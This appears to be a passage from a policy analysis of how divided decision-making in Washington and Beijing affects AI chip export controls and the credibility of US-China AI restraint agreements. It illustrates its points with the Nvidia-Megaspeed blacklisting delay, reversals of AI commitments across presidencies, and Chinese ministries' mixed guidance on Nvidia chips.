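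Nvidia also has its own reasons to sell. It earns money from both sides of the race, and two-country race models leave out a supplier whose profits depend on selling to both. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Teter helped direct nearly $10.5 million of lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve the industry's sales to China. Its sources said he spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. The sum is small compared with what was at stake. It is about 0.2 per cent of the more than $4.8 billion that a single data centre company, Singapore-based Megaspeed, had spent on Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024.

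The officials who made the decisions heard Nvidia's side constantly, and Nvidia knew far more than they did about who was buying its chips. This doesn't show that Nvidia changed any decision. Catalini and Rugaber report in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that a person familiar with the bureau's investigation of Megaspeed denied that Nvidia had intervened in it.

### Three approvals and no action

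The bureau began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was passing restricted chips to Chinese buyers, and later handed the case to the Justice Department. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

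The main account of what happened next inside the government is *Scoop: Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), which the news site Axios published on 11 November. Its six high-level sources had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. They said that in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, Trump approved action against suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips, while Lutnick and Kessler resisted. In May a classified memo also warned the president and other officials about Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed employee whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. China's government has called the allegation groundless.

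On 5 November Lutnick met four other senior officials in the White House: Scott Bessent of the Treasury, Pete Hegseth of Defense, Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and national security adviser, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Bessent asked why Commerce hadn't acted, especially against Megaspeed, and the others took his side. Lutnick seemed to agree but muttered that he needed to check with the president. Someone proposed checking with him that day.

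In the Oval Office, Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the curbs. Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war, and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside, the sources said, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", and his colleagues objected that Trump had already decided.

A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. The New York Times published a milder version, *Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair* (Swanson and Mickle, 2026), in which Lutnick answers Bessent by saying that Commerce could now move quickly. Swanson and Mickle also describe an earlier meeting of deputies where Kessler put off a decision on blacklisting Megaspeed because it was up to Lutnick.

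Two days after the Axios report, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, State, the trade representative and Defense (which the administration calls the War Department) had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). Bessent is therefore a named source for the disagreement between departments, though he has an interest in blaming Commerce. The claim that Trump approved the curbs three times still depends on anonymous sources, and the ones quoted were plainly frustrated with Lutnick.

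The rules of the blacklist committee make the delay more puzzling. State, Defense and the Treasury have three of its five votes, enough to add a company. If the Treasury didn't take part in this case, State and Defense had two of four votes, and Energy, whose view is unknown, could have cast the deciding one. The public record doesn't show whether anyone forced a vote. Departments may have preferred to persuade the commerce secretary, an old friend of the president, rather than outvote him. Commerce also chairs the committee and publishes its decisions.

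The formal majority rule seems to have given Commerce a veto in practice. Commerce's leaders could also reportedly approve H200 sales over other departments' objections, so they could either block or approve sales. A model that treated the United States as a single actor with Lutnick's preferences would have predicted US policy quite well from May to early November, but it would have failed two weeks later. The modeller would also have had to know in advance whose preferences to use.

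### Allison's models applied to the delay

Allison's rational actor model treats the delay as a national choice. In this explanation, the United States wanted to keep chips from Chinese smugglers and avoid a trade conflict with China, and it judged that blacklisting Megaspeed would do more harm than good. The explanation fits the wider pattern well. Mollman cites Reuters reports that the government had added no companies to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, and had held off on more than 100 companies that it considered possible security risks. One concern was tension with Beijing. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed on its own initiative, so waiting may have done little immediate harm.

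This model less easily explains why a president would approve the curbs three times and get no result, or why the policy changed when it did. Little about China changed between 5 and 23 November, but newspapers reported the affair and Huang resigned on 12 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to the scandal.

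Organisational routine probably accounts for some of the lost months, but not for which decisions went slowly. Several departments were involved, and the case was handed to the Justice Department. Agencies sometimes wait for a criminal investigation to finish so as not to alert the suspect, but Megaspeed already knew it was under scrutiny, since American and Singaporean officials had inspected its site and interviewed its chief executive in 2025. The bureau published its 132-page rule 11 days after the Oval Office meeting and filed the blacklisting a week later. Staff are very unlikely to have started such a long rule from scratch on 5 November. If The Information's account is right, the bureau could also speed up H200 licences when Kessler wanted them.

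Bargaining among officials explains more of what happened. Lutnick had little support among his colleagues, but he controlled the department that had to act and could speak to the president privately. His more numerous opponents arranged for him to argue his case in front of them instead of alone with the president. When that did not seem to work, some of them talked to reporters. The public quarrel then drew in Congress, which made further delay more damaging for everyone.

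The popular version of this model, in which officials take the view that suits their post, explains the dispute less well. Bessent had led trade talks with China, so he had reason to avoid provoking Beijing, yet he pressed hardest for the curbs. The officials may also have disagreed about facts more than goals. Lutnick's stated objection was that China would retaliate, and his colleagues answered with another claim about China's behaviour.

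### Did the president want the curbs?

Trump chose Lutnick, could dismiss him, and could have called the next day to ask whether Commerce had acted. Bendor and Hammond raised this objection to Allison's account of bargaining, and it applies with some force here. If a president can get his way and doesn't, he may not have much wanted to, so the delay may reflect Trump's own mixed feelings. In that case, treating the government as one player would be accurate after all.

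Several facts support this reading. Commerce could hardly have kept more than 100 companies off the blacklist for a year without the White House noticing. Trump had approved the H200 sales himself. After the Axios report, a White House official said that Trump "maintains complete confidence" in Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Trump sticks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick despite Nvidia inaction*). One of the officials who complained of stalling also said that Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone to change his mind. If Lutnick succeeded, the order no longer stood and he wasn't disobeying it.

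Research on principals and agents offers another explanation. Leaders are often advised to appoint allies, because officials who share their aims need less watching, but an official may share those aims on only some subjects. Lutnick had been close to Trump for three decades and helped lead his transition to the presidency. When the White House defended him, it praised his work on tariffs and trade deals. A secretary who shares the president's wish for trade deals may be the wrong person to impose curbs that could disrupt a deal.

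The ally also knows more than the boss. A president who sees no result after a month can't easily tell whether lawyers are checking the rule or the secretary is stalling. Writing about Congress in 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described a remedy that takes less effort than constant monitoring. The boss relies on other people to report trouble, much as a fire department relies on alarms. Bessent and his colleagues reported trouble to Trump in this way. But a warning is useful only if the boss responds, and someone with private access can persuade him that it was false.

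A president's threat to dismiss a secretary is weak when the two are friends. Suppose the secretary gains 1 from each month of delay and would lose 20 if dismissed. He will stall as long as the chance of dismissal is below 5 per cent a month. Suppose also that the curbs are worth 4 to the president, who would lose 6 by dismissing an old ally. The president won't dismiss him to get the curbs, and the secretary knows it. If newspapers then report the affair, the president needs to look firm, and the curbs become worth 8 to him. That is more than he would lose by dismissing the secretary, so the threat becomes credible, and the secretary stops stalling and keeps his job.

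That is roughly what happened in November. Reuters reported that White House officials were discussing Lutnick's removal. Commerce then issued the rule and blacklisted Megaspeed, and Lutnick was still in office in early December. A president who gets no curbs for six months must want them less than he wants to avoid forcing the issue, but he may still want them. Similarly, in Jo's model of a manager and a boss, the tests lasted as long as the boss would tolerate, regardless of what the boss would have chosen alone.

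The two explanations predict much the same events, and the evidence doesn't clearly favor either. The period after 5 November is the least informative, since 18 days from a decision to a blacklisting is not slow for a government, and Axios published its report after only six. The months after the May and August approvals are better evidence of stalling, if those approvals took place and Trump didn't withdraw them. It seems most likely that he wanted both calm relations with Beijing and action against smugglers, and that Lutnick's resistance let him avoid choosing between them until the scandal broke.

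Even if everyone obeys the president, a two-player model still requires him to have stable preferences, and he doesn't have them if his decision depends on who spoke to him last.

### What Beijing could infer

Chinese officials had to work out American intentions from what they could see. Before November 2026, they saw the US approve H200 sales and add no names to its blacklist for a year. They could naturally infer that Washington had decided to trade chip controls for calmer relations and revenue.

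Suppose Beijing initially thinks the American president is equally likely to be accommodating or strict. An accommodating president has a 90 per cent chance of going a year without blacklisting anyone, and a strict one has a 20 per cent chance. If Beijing treats the United States as one player, a year without blacklisting should raise its estimate of the chance that the president is accommodating from 50 to 82 per cent.

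Suppose Beijing also believes the Commerce Department has a 60 per cent chance of blocking any blacklisting, whoever is president. A quiet year then has a 96 per cent chance under an accommodating president and a 68 per cent chance under a strict one. After a quiet year, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the president is accommodating should rise only to 59 per cent. Beijing can learn much less about a president from the behaviour of a divided government, and a Chinese planner who ignores the division will be far too confident.

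The same mistake could happen in the other direction. A planner with a two-player model would look for the change in American strategy, or the Chinese action, that had provoked two tough measures within eight days in November. The cause seems to have been a scandal in Washington. If Beijing treated the measures as a deliberate escalation, it could retaliate against a decision that had little to do with it.

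An agreement to slow down AI would face the same difficulty. With the RAND payoffs used earlier and a shared cost of 3, China does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance of American restraint is at least two thirds. In a two-player model, China should therefore hold back if it is 80 per cent sure that the president means his promise. But if it also thinks there is a one in four chance that his officials won't carry the promise out, the chance of American restraint drops to 60 per cent, and China should accelerate. Another sincere promise from the president wouldn't solve this. Chinese officials would need evidence that the departments do what he tells them, and the public reports of November 2026 gave them reason to doubt it.

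A divided US government offers Beijing some comfort, because a threat can also go unfulfilled. If an American president threatened to cut off chips in response to China accelerating, Beijing would have the same doubts about whether his officials would follow through.

### Congress and the defence bill

When a department doesn't act, Congress can make delay unpleasant for the people in charge or take the decision away from them.

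Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then withdrew. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called this "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to testify, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). Scott also ordered Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro to preserve documents. The committee later set a sworn interview for 17 December (Stanciuc, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*, 2026). Three unnamed people cited in EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026) said the White House had first directed him not to attend. If so, the president's staff were shielding an official who had supposedly defied the president, which fits better with mixed preferences than with disobedience.

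The pressure will continue after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when Elizabeth Warren is due to chair the committee. She has demanded that Lutnick and Kessler explain why they left loopholes open. Commerce officials will then answer to a president and a Congress that want different things, and may be able to use the demands of one to resist the other.

Writing the controls into law is harder. Legislators usually try to attach them to the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year and a president who vetoes it also blocks provisions the armed forces need. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the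 AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can with large arms sales.

A law could remove the discretion that made the 2026 delay possible, but only if its wording were precise. Requiring Commerce to "consider" blacklisting suspected smugglers would have changed nothing in May. If the law had instead required publication within 30 days of a majority vote by the departments, State, Defense and the Treasury could have acted without Lutnick, provided that all three had votes. The drawback of strict wording is that a president who can't relax the controls can't offer Beijing chip access in return for restraint on AI, though Beijing would have more reason to believe that the controls would last.

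Stanciuc reported that in November 2026 Congress was moving to tighten the chip controls. Congress needs two thirds of both houses to pass stricter controls without the president's signature. A president with mixed preferences therefore has a second chance to avoid the choice: he can let negotiators drop the provision before the bill reaches him.

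## US AI safety policy under successive presidents

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. A new president can cancel many of his predecessor's decisions, whereas the Commerce Department could only delay the chip curbs it disliked. Models of an AI race that give the United States one set of preferences leave out such reversals, although a rival has to consider them before trusting an American promise.

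### Four commitments from the Biden years

Trump's second administration inherited four commitments on AI from Biden's.

| Commitment | Promise | Legal form | Fate under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Companies share safety test results with the government | Executive order | Repealed |
| AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements, 2023–24 | Government scientists test new models | Office inside an agency, with voluntary agreements | Renamed twice, kept |
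| Chip diffusion rule, January 2025 | Worldwide limits on who can buy advanced AI chips | Agency rule | Dropped before most of it took effect |
| Statement with China, November 2024 | Humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by two leaders | Left unclear |

The 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Even so, CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes the order as light-touch. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and the technology did not change on the day he repealed it, so the repeal is good evidence that the two presidents wanted different things.

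In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover some leading companies or make the results public. In June 2025, Trump's Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", but had it continue testing models. Google, Microsoft and xAI later also agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

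The centre has since become less useful to outsiders. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had no permanent head. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Two former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften its findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

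Biden's officials announced the chip diffusion rule a week before they left office. It let close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on sales to rivals such as China. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Eighteen months later the department issued a narrower rule on chips in overseas data centres, so it was still concerned about chips reaching China through other countries.

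Biden and Xi Jinping made the promise about nuclear weapons at a meeting in Peru. Each government published its own account of the agreement, and there are no inspections or penalties to enforce it. Neither appears to have withdrawn the promise since, but neither would have to announce it. The promise is easy to keep, because no government wants to lose control of its own missiles. The month after the meeting, Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence act as a statement of US policy.

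### Executive orders, rules, statutes and treaties

An executive order is a president's instruction to his officials, and a successor can revoke it with a signature. Outsiders usually can't force the government to carry one out. Trump's order on AI testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

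To make or repeal a rule under powers Congress has given it, a department must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision. Courts can block a repeal that the department hasn't properly justified. But Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements, so Commerce could quickly drop the diffusion rule and issue a new one without a comment period.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the AI testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. If the bill became law, a president couldn't abolish the centre alone, because repealing a statute takes a vote of both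 houses and usually the president's signature. The law wouldn't guarantee the centre's funding, which Congress approves separately.

A treaty is harder for the United States to join than to leave, because joining requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew the country from a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump withdrew it from one banning a class of missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. But both treaties required six months' notice, which puts a rival in a much better position than if it learned of the reversal after the other side had begun to race.

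### Restraint when the next government may reverse it

A repeated game can show how much turnover an agreement can survive. Suppose two countries each get 2 a year while both hold back and 1 a year while both race. A country that cheats gets 5 that year, and both race permanently afterwards. Each country values a payoff next year at 90 per cent of the same payoff now (a discount factor of 0.9).

A country that cheats gets 4 more than it would from mutual racing, but only in the year it cheats. Restraint brings 1 more than racing in every year that the agreement lasts. If the agreement survives each year with probability q and the discount factor is 0.9, the gains from restraint add up to 1 + 0.9q + (0.9q)² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.9q). Restraint holds when this total is at least 4, which requires 0.9q to be at least 0.75.

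| Chance of reversal every four years | Yearly chance of survival | Times the discount factor | Gain from restraint | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.900 | 10.0 | Yes |
| One in four | 0.931 | 0.838 | 6.2 | Yes |
| One in two | 0.841 | 0.757 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Three in four | 0.707 | 0.636 | 2.8 | No |

Each country's view of the danger is the same in the last two rows. When the chance of reversal is three in four, a government can't persuade its rival to hold back, even if it would honour the agreement for as long as it held office.

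The calculation assumes that a reversal ends the agreement and both countries start racing at the same time. If a new American government instead accelerates without warning while China is still holding back, China gets 0 that year instead of 1. With a one in two chance of reversal, restraint is then worth about 3.5 to China, less than the 4 it would gain by cheating first. A notice period could save the agreement by preventing that loss.

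The table also spreads the risk of reversal evenly over the years, but American presidents usually change on known dates. If the whole one-in-two risk falls at the end of each four-year term, restraint in the last year is worth only 3.3, and both countries do better by cheating. Both can foresee this, so they have less reason to hold back the year before, and in this example the agreement fails from the start. The example does not account for how elections change what leaders want.

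Trump's administration dropped two of Biden's four commitments within four months. These reversals aren't enough evidence to estimate how long an AI treaty would last, since neither commitment was a treaty. But the agreement in this game fails if the chance of reversal is above about 52 per cent every four years, and a Chinese planner could reasonably doubt that the real chance is lower.

### What happens to commitments when leaders change

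In a 2004 article, the political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith used data on trade between pairs of countries to test how a change of leader affects cooperation. A change in a nondemocratic country tended to disrupt trade, but a change in a democracy had little effect. They explain this with a theory in which other countries punish the leader who cheated rather than the country, and resume cooperation with the leader's successor. This gives voters a reason to remove a leader who cheats, so a democratic leader who expects to be removed for cheating is less likely to do it.

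In a 2009 article, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied military alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 1989. They recorded whether each new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous one. Such a change made nondemocratic states more likely to break an alliance. They found no such effect in democracies.

These results suggest that the United States should be a fairly reliable partner, and that a change of leader in China might endanger an agreement more. The US record on AI looks worse, probably because of the kind of commitment involved. Democratic institutions can slow down a new leader only if undoing a predecessor's policy requires their approval, and Trump didn't need anyone's vote to revoke Biden's order. By contrast, many alliances rest on treaties that legislatures approved, and trade continues partly because thousands of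 companies profit from it.

American policy on the Paris climate agreement fits this explanation. Barack Obama joined it without a Senate vote, Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump ordered another withdrawal. The alliance results may also overstate how well commitments last, because governments can avoid signing alliances they expect their successors to break. An agreement to slow down AI would be new and contested, so it might not last as well as the average alliance.

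### How Trump's administration returned to testing

Less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed one of his own on the risks of advanced AI. The main cause was Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had favoured deregulation. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors.

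The order came out of a dispute among Trump's advisers. The draft had reportedly asked companies to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and some officials wanted to make sharing compulsory. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the adviser David Sacks got the period cut to 30 days and kept sharing voluntary. He and another official, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for a clause stating that the order doesn't authorise compulsory licences, and the final text includes it.

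Under the order, which Trump signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It recommends independent assessment by research centres that don't depend on AI companies for money.

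Within weeks, the government went beyond the order. On 12 June, Commerce imposed the export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models, Mythos and Fable. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly refuse a voluntary request after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

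The think tank is a firm critic of Trump, but OpenAI's announcement supports the think tank's argument, since the company wrote that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Congress had already given presidents broad powers over exports, which Trump could use without a new law. Powers set in statute can pass from one president to the next, and each president can use them differently.

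By mid-October, the government had still not published the framework that was supposed to explain the new system, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Caputo and Curi reported in August that the framework covered only closed models, which developers don't let others download, that it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" abilities or national security risks, and that it gave the review to various officials instead of a single office. In September, they reported that it also lacked a standard for reporting incidents publicly. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

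On 29 September, leading AI companies and the White House announced a voluntary safety accord. At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). ABC News reported that Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but that his administration hasn't explained how it will check on them. Another order signed that day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The following week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

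Biden required companies to report test results. In his order, Trump only asks for access to certain models, but his officials have delayed one release and forced two models out of public use. His officials have also focused on hacking, and the Congressional Research Service describes a shift from making AI behave as people intend to protecting it and other systems from attack. Federal control in the summer of 2026 was arguably stricter than under Biden for models with dangerous hacking abilities, but it may have been weaker for other dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers.

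A modeller who gave each president his own preferences would have predicted the repeal of January 2025 but probably not the return to testing in June 2026. Trump may have wanted the same things throughout and responded to new evidence about what AI could do, as a rational actor should. Similarly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that government policy was typically reactive in their role-play games. They also found that a transfer of American power to the right could set back AI policy, which fits the repeal better than the return to testing.

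Trump returned to testing through a secret, voluntary framework, which doesn't help much with a foreign agreement. If the United States stopped reviewing models, China might not find out for months. China also couldn't rely on the next president to continue the reviews, since a president could end them without a new law or even an announcement.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on the most advanced AI systems. California's law, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as Biden's order. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's law requires such reports within 72 hours. These state laws impose requirements that the federal framework lacks, and they keep part of Biden's approach in force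 because a president cannot revoke them.

Companies usually can't run one safety process for Californians and another for everyone else, so a large state's law can affect the whole country. People who model an AI race therefore have some reason to assume a minimum level of care at American labs, whoever is president. That minimum is modest, because a lab can publish a safety plan and report incidents without slowing down.

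The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, with little success so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing such laws. In December, Trump ordered federal agencies to oppose state rules, but only Congress or the courts can set aside a state statute. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* still warned developers of elevated risks from state law six months later. The Justice Department joined a suit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). The White House also proposed a federal law to replace state ones, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as not enacted.

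The administration's interest in overriding state laws has varied. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the June order left out the override, although it had been a priority six months earlier.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws argue that companies should not have to follow dozens of different laws, and that the states add more decision-makers to an already divided government. Foreign governments can't make treaties with the states, because the Constitution forbids it. California could loosen or tighten its rules during a negotiation between Washington and Beijing.

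If Congress overrides state AI laws, the effect on continuity depends on what replaces them. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would override many state laws but also put the testing centre into law and add safety provisions for frontier models. The bill could replace several limited state laws with a stronger federal one that a later president couldn't revoke. An override without such provisions would remove the states' protections at once and leave more of American policy to whoever is president.

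The sponsors of these three laws issued the September letter calling on the labs to negotiate a common pace. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) added in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that such a deal would not replace government action.

### When a new leader helps cooperation

Turnover can also start cooperation. A new leader hasn't staked his reputation on the old quarrel, and his rival may be willing to make a new attempt at cooperation. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985, and within three years he and Ronald Reagan signed the missile treaty that Trump later left. McGillivray and Allan Stam studied 47 cases of economic sanctions and found that a change of leader strongly affected how long sanctions lasted in nondemocratic states, but not in democracies.

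In the repeated game, however, fresh starts can make cheating more attractive. Suppose that once a race has begun, there is a one in two chance every four years that a new government restores the agreement, even if cheating started the race. Cheating then leads to a few years of racing instead of a permanent race. Restraint now requires the discount factor times the yearly chance of survival to be at least 0.86, so it fails at 0.757. McGillivray and Smith's theory avoids this problem if leaders who cheat lose office, but voters may not remove a leader for breaking a promise to a rival they dislike.

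Some policies continue from one president to the next without being reintroduced or written into a treaty. The controls on chip sales to China that Biden introduced in October 2022 are still in force, although Trump has allowed sales of some older chips. Biden kept many of the tariffs on Chinese goods from Trump's first term. Each president had his own reasons to continue these policies, and both parties wanted to stay ahead of China.

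Policies meant to beat China may therefore outlast policies meant to slow AI down. The return of testing is a partial exception, since it lets the government delay new models. But testing returned after hacking had become a threat to American security, and Trump already cared about security. An agreement with China would be more likely to survive a change of president if it also protected against something the next president would probably fear, such as the theft of powerful models or attacks on the power grid.

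## China: ministries, local governments and companies divided over American chips

China's policy on American chips has changed several times under Xi Jinping, who has led the country since 2012. American planners have little reason to fear that an election will reverse Chinese AI policy, but the policy can change without one. In mid-January 2026, customs officials reportedly barred Nvidia's H200 from the country. By the end of the month, two ministries had reportedly approved purchases of more than 400,000 of them. The government may have adjusted its plan, or different parts of it may have disagreed.

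### Fragmented authoritarianism

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michael Oksenberg studied Chinese energy decisions, including the plan for the Three Gorges Dam. They found that an order from the top was often only the start of a long negotiation. In this view, which scholars call fragmented authoritarianism, bargaining among ministries, localities and other state bodies below the top leadership shapes policy.

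The bargaining comes from the way China divides authority. Many local offices have two bosses. A city's industry bureau, for example, answers to both the ministry in Beijing and the city government, and it can't satisfy both if the ministry wants fewer data centres and the mayor wants more. Ministries and provinces also have the same rank, and bodies of equal rank can't give each other binding orders. A ministry that needs a province's help has to offer it something, such as money or a permit, or persuade someone more senior to step in. Top leaders can settle any dispute, but they have time for only a few, and much of their information comes from the bodies that are arguing.

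In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009), Mertha revised this account after comparing three disputes over hydropower. He found that the same rules still governed policymaking but more people could take part, including journalists, campaign groups and officials from outside the usual circle. These newcomers influenced policy by framing issues well. Framing could also affect who decides on chips. If officials see an imported chip as a security risk, the internet regulator has the best claim to decide, but if they see it as a tool for industry, the economic ministries do.

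### Who has a say over AI

| Body | Main role in AI | Likely interest in American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership under Xi | Sets priorities and can overrule everyone else | Self-reliance and relations with Washington |
| Planning commission (NDRC) | Steers large investments | Long-term self-reliance |
| Industry ministry | Oversees chipmakers and much of the technology industry | Growth of both chipmakers and AI companies |
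| Science ministry | Supports research | Computing power for researchers |
| Commerce ministry | Handles trade and trade disputes | Leverage in trade talks |
| Internet regulator (CAC) | Regulates online services, including chatbots | Hidden security flaws |
| Provinces and cities | Subsidise companies and data centres | Local growth |
| Armed forces | Buy and develop military AI | Capability and security |
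| Private companies | Build most of the leading models | Computing power now |

The last column infers each body's interest from its job, which can mislead, as Bessent's support for chip curbs showed in Washington.

The Communist Party outranks the ministries. In 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct technology policy, and the science ministry lost several functions. The internet regulator is also the office of a party commission, which gives it more influence than an ordinary agency. The armed forces answer to a military commission that Xi chairs, so the ministries have no authority over them. Neither the armed forces nor the science ministry has a visible role in accounts of the chip decisions, though either could have influenced those decisions privately.

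### From the H20 to the H200

When Huang visited Beijing in July 2025, the US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Some ministries welcomed him, according to TechCentral.ie's *China puts restrictions on Nvidia following moves by Trump administration* (2025). That month Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and three bodies began to press companies to buy fewer H20s, though their requests differed, according to Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The internet regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop new orders. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* adds that the halt was to last until a security review ended, and that companies risked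 large fines if they ignored it. The industry ministry backed up the message in separate conversations. The planning commission went further and asked companies to buy no Nvidia chips at all.

Other reports describe softer guidance. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that officials discouraged the H20 most strongly for government and national security work. In *Nvidia's H20 chips under fire in China*, Kumar cites a Reuters report that regulators called in Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to explain their purchases. A company that had received all these messages might reasonably have been unsure whether it could still buy H20s for commercial uses such as a shopping app.

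The H200 mattered more than the H20 because it was about six times as powerful. After Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025, the planning commission and the industry ministry asked companies how many they needed, according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*. One proposal was to tie each company's quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought. Officials were expected to convey the decision through "window guidance", which is informal and unpublished.

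| Date | Reported decision | Who acted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Summons Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 | Internet regulator | Public notice |
| July–August 2025 | Tell companies to stop buying H20s | Internet regulator, industry ministry, planning commission | Unnamed sources |
| September 2025 | Tells companies to cancel orders for a third chip, the RTX Pro 6000D | Internet regulator | Unnamed sources |
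| Mid-January 2026 | Bars the H200 | Customs | Unnamed sources |
| Late January 2026 | Approve more than 400,000 H200s, with conditions to follow | Industry and commerce ministries, planning commission | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Agrees to let some companies buy limited numbers | Unspecified officials | Unnamed sources |
| August 2026 | Let about 20,000 H200s into the mainland | Unspecified regulators | Unnamed sources |

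Only the first row rests on a Chinese government document. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) describes this notice, in which the regulator raised concerns that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied this. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports the September order. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips it covered.

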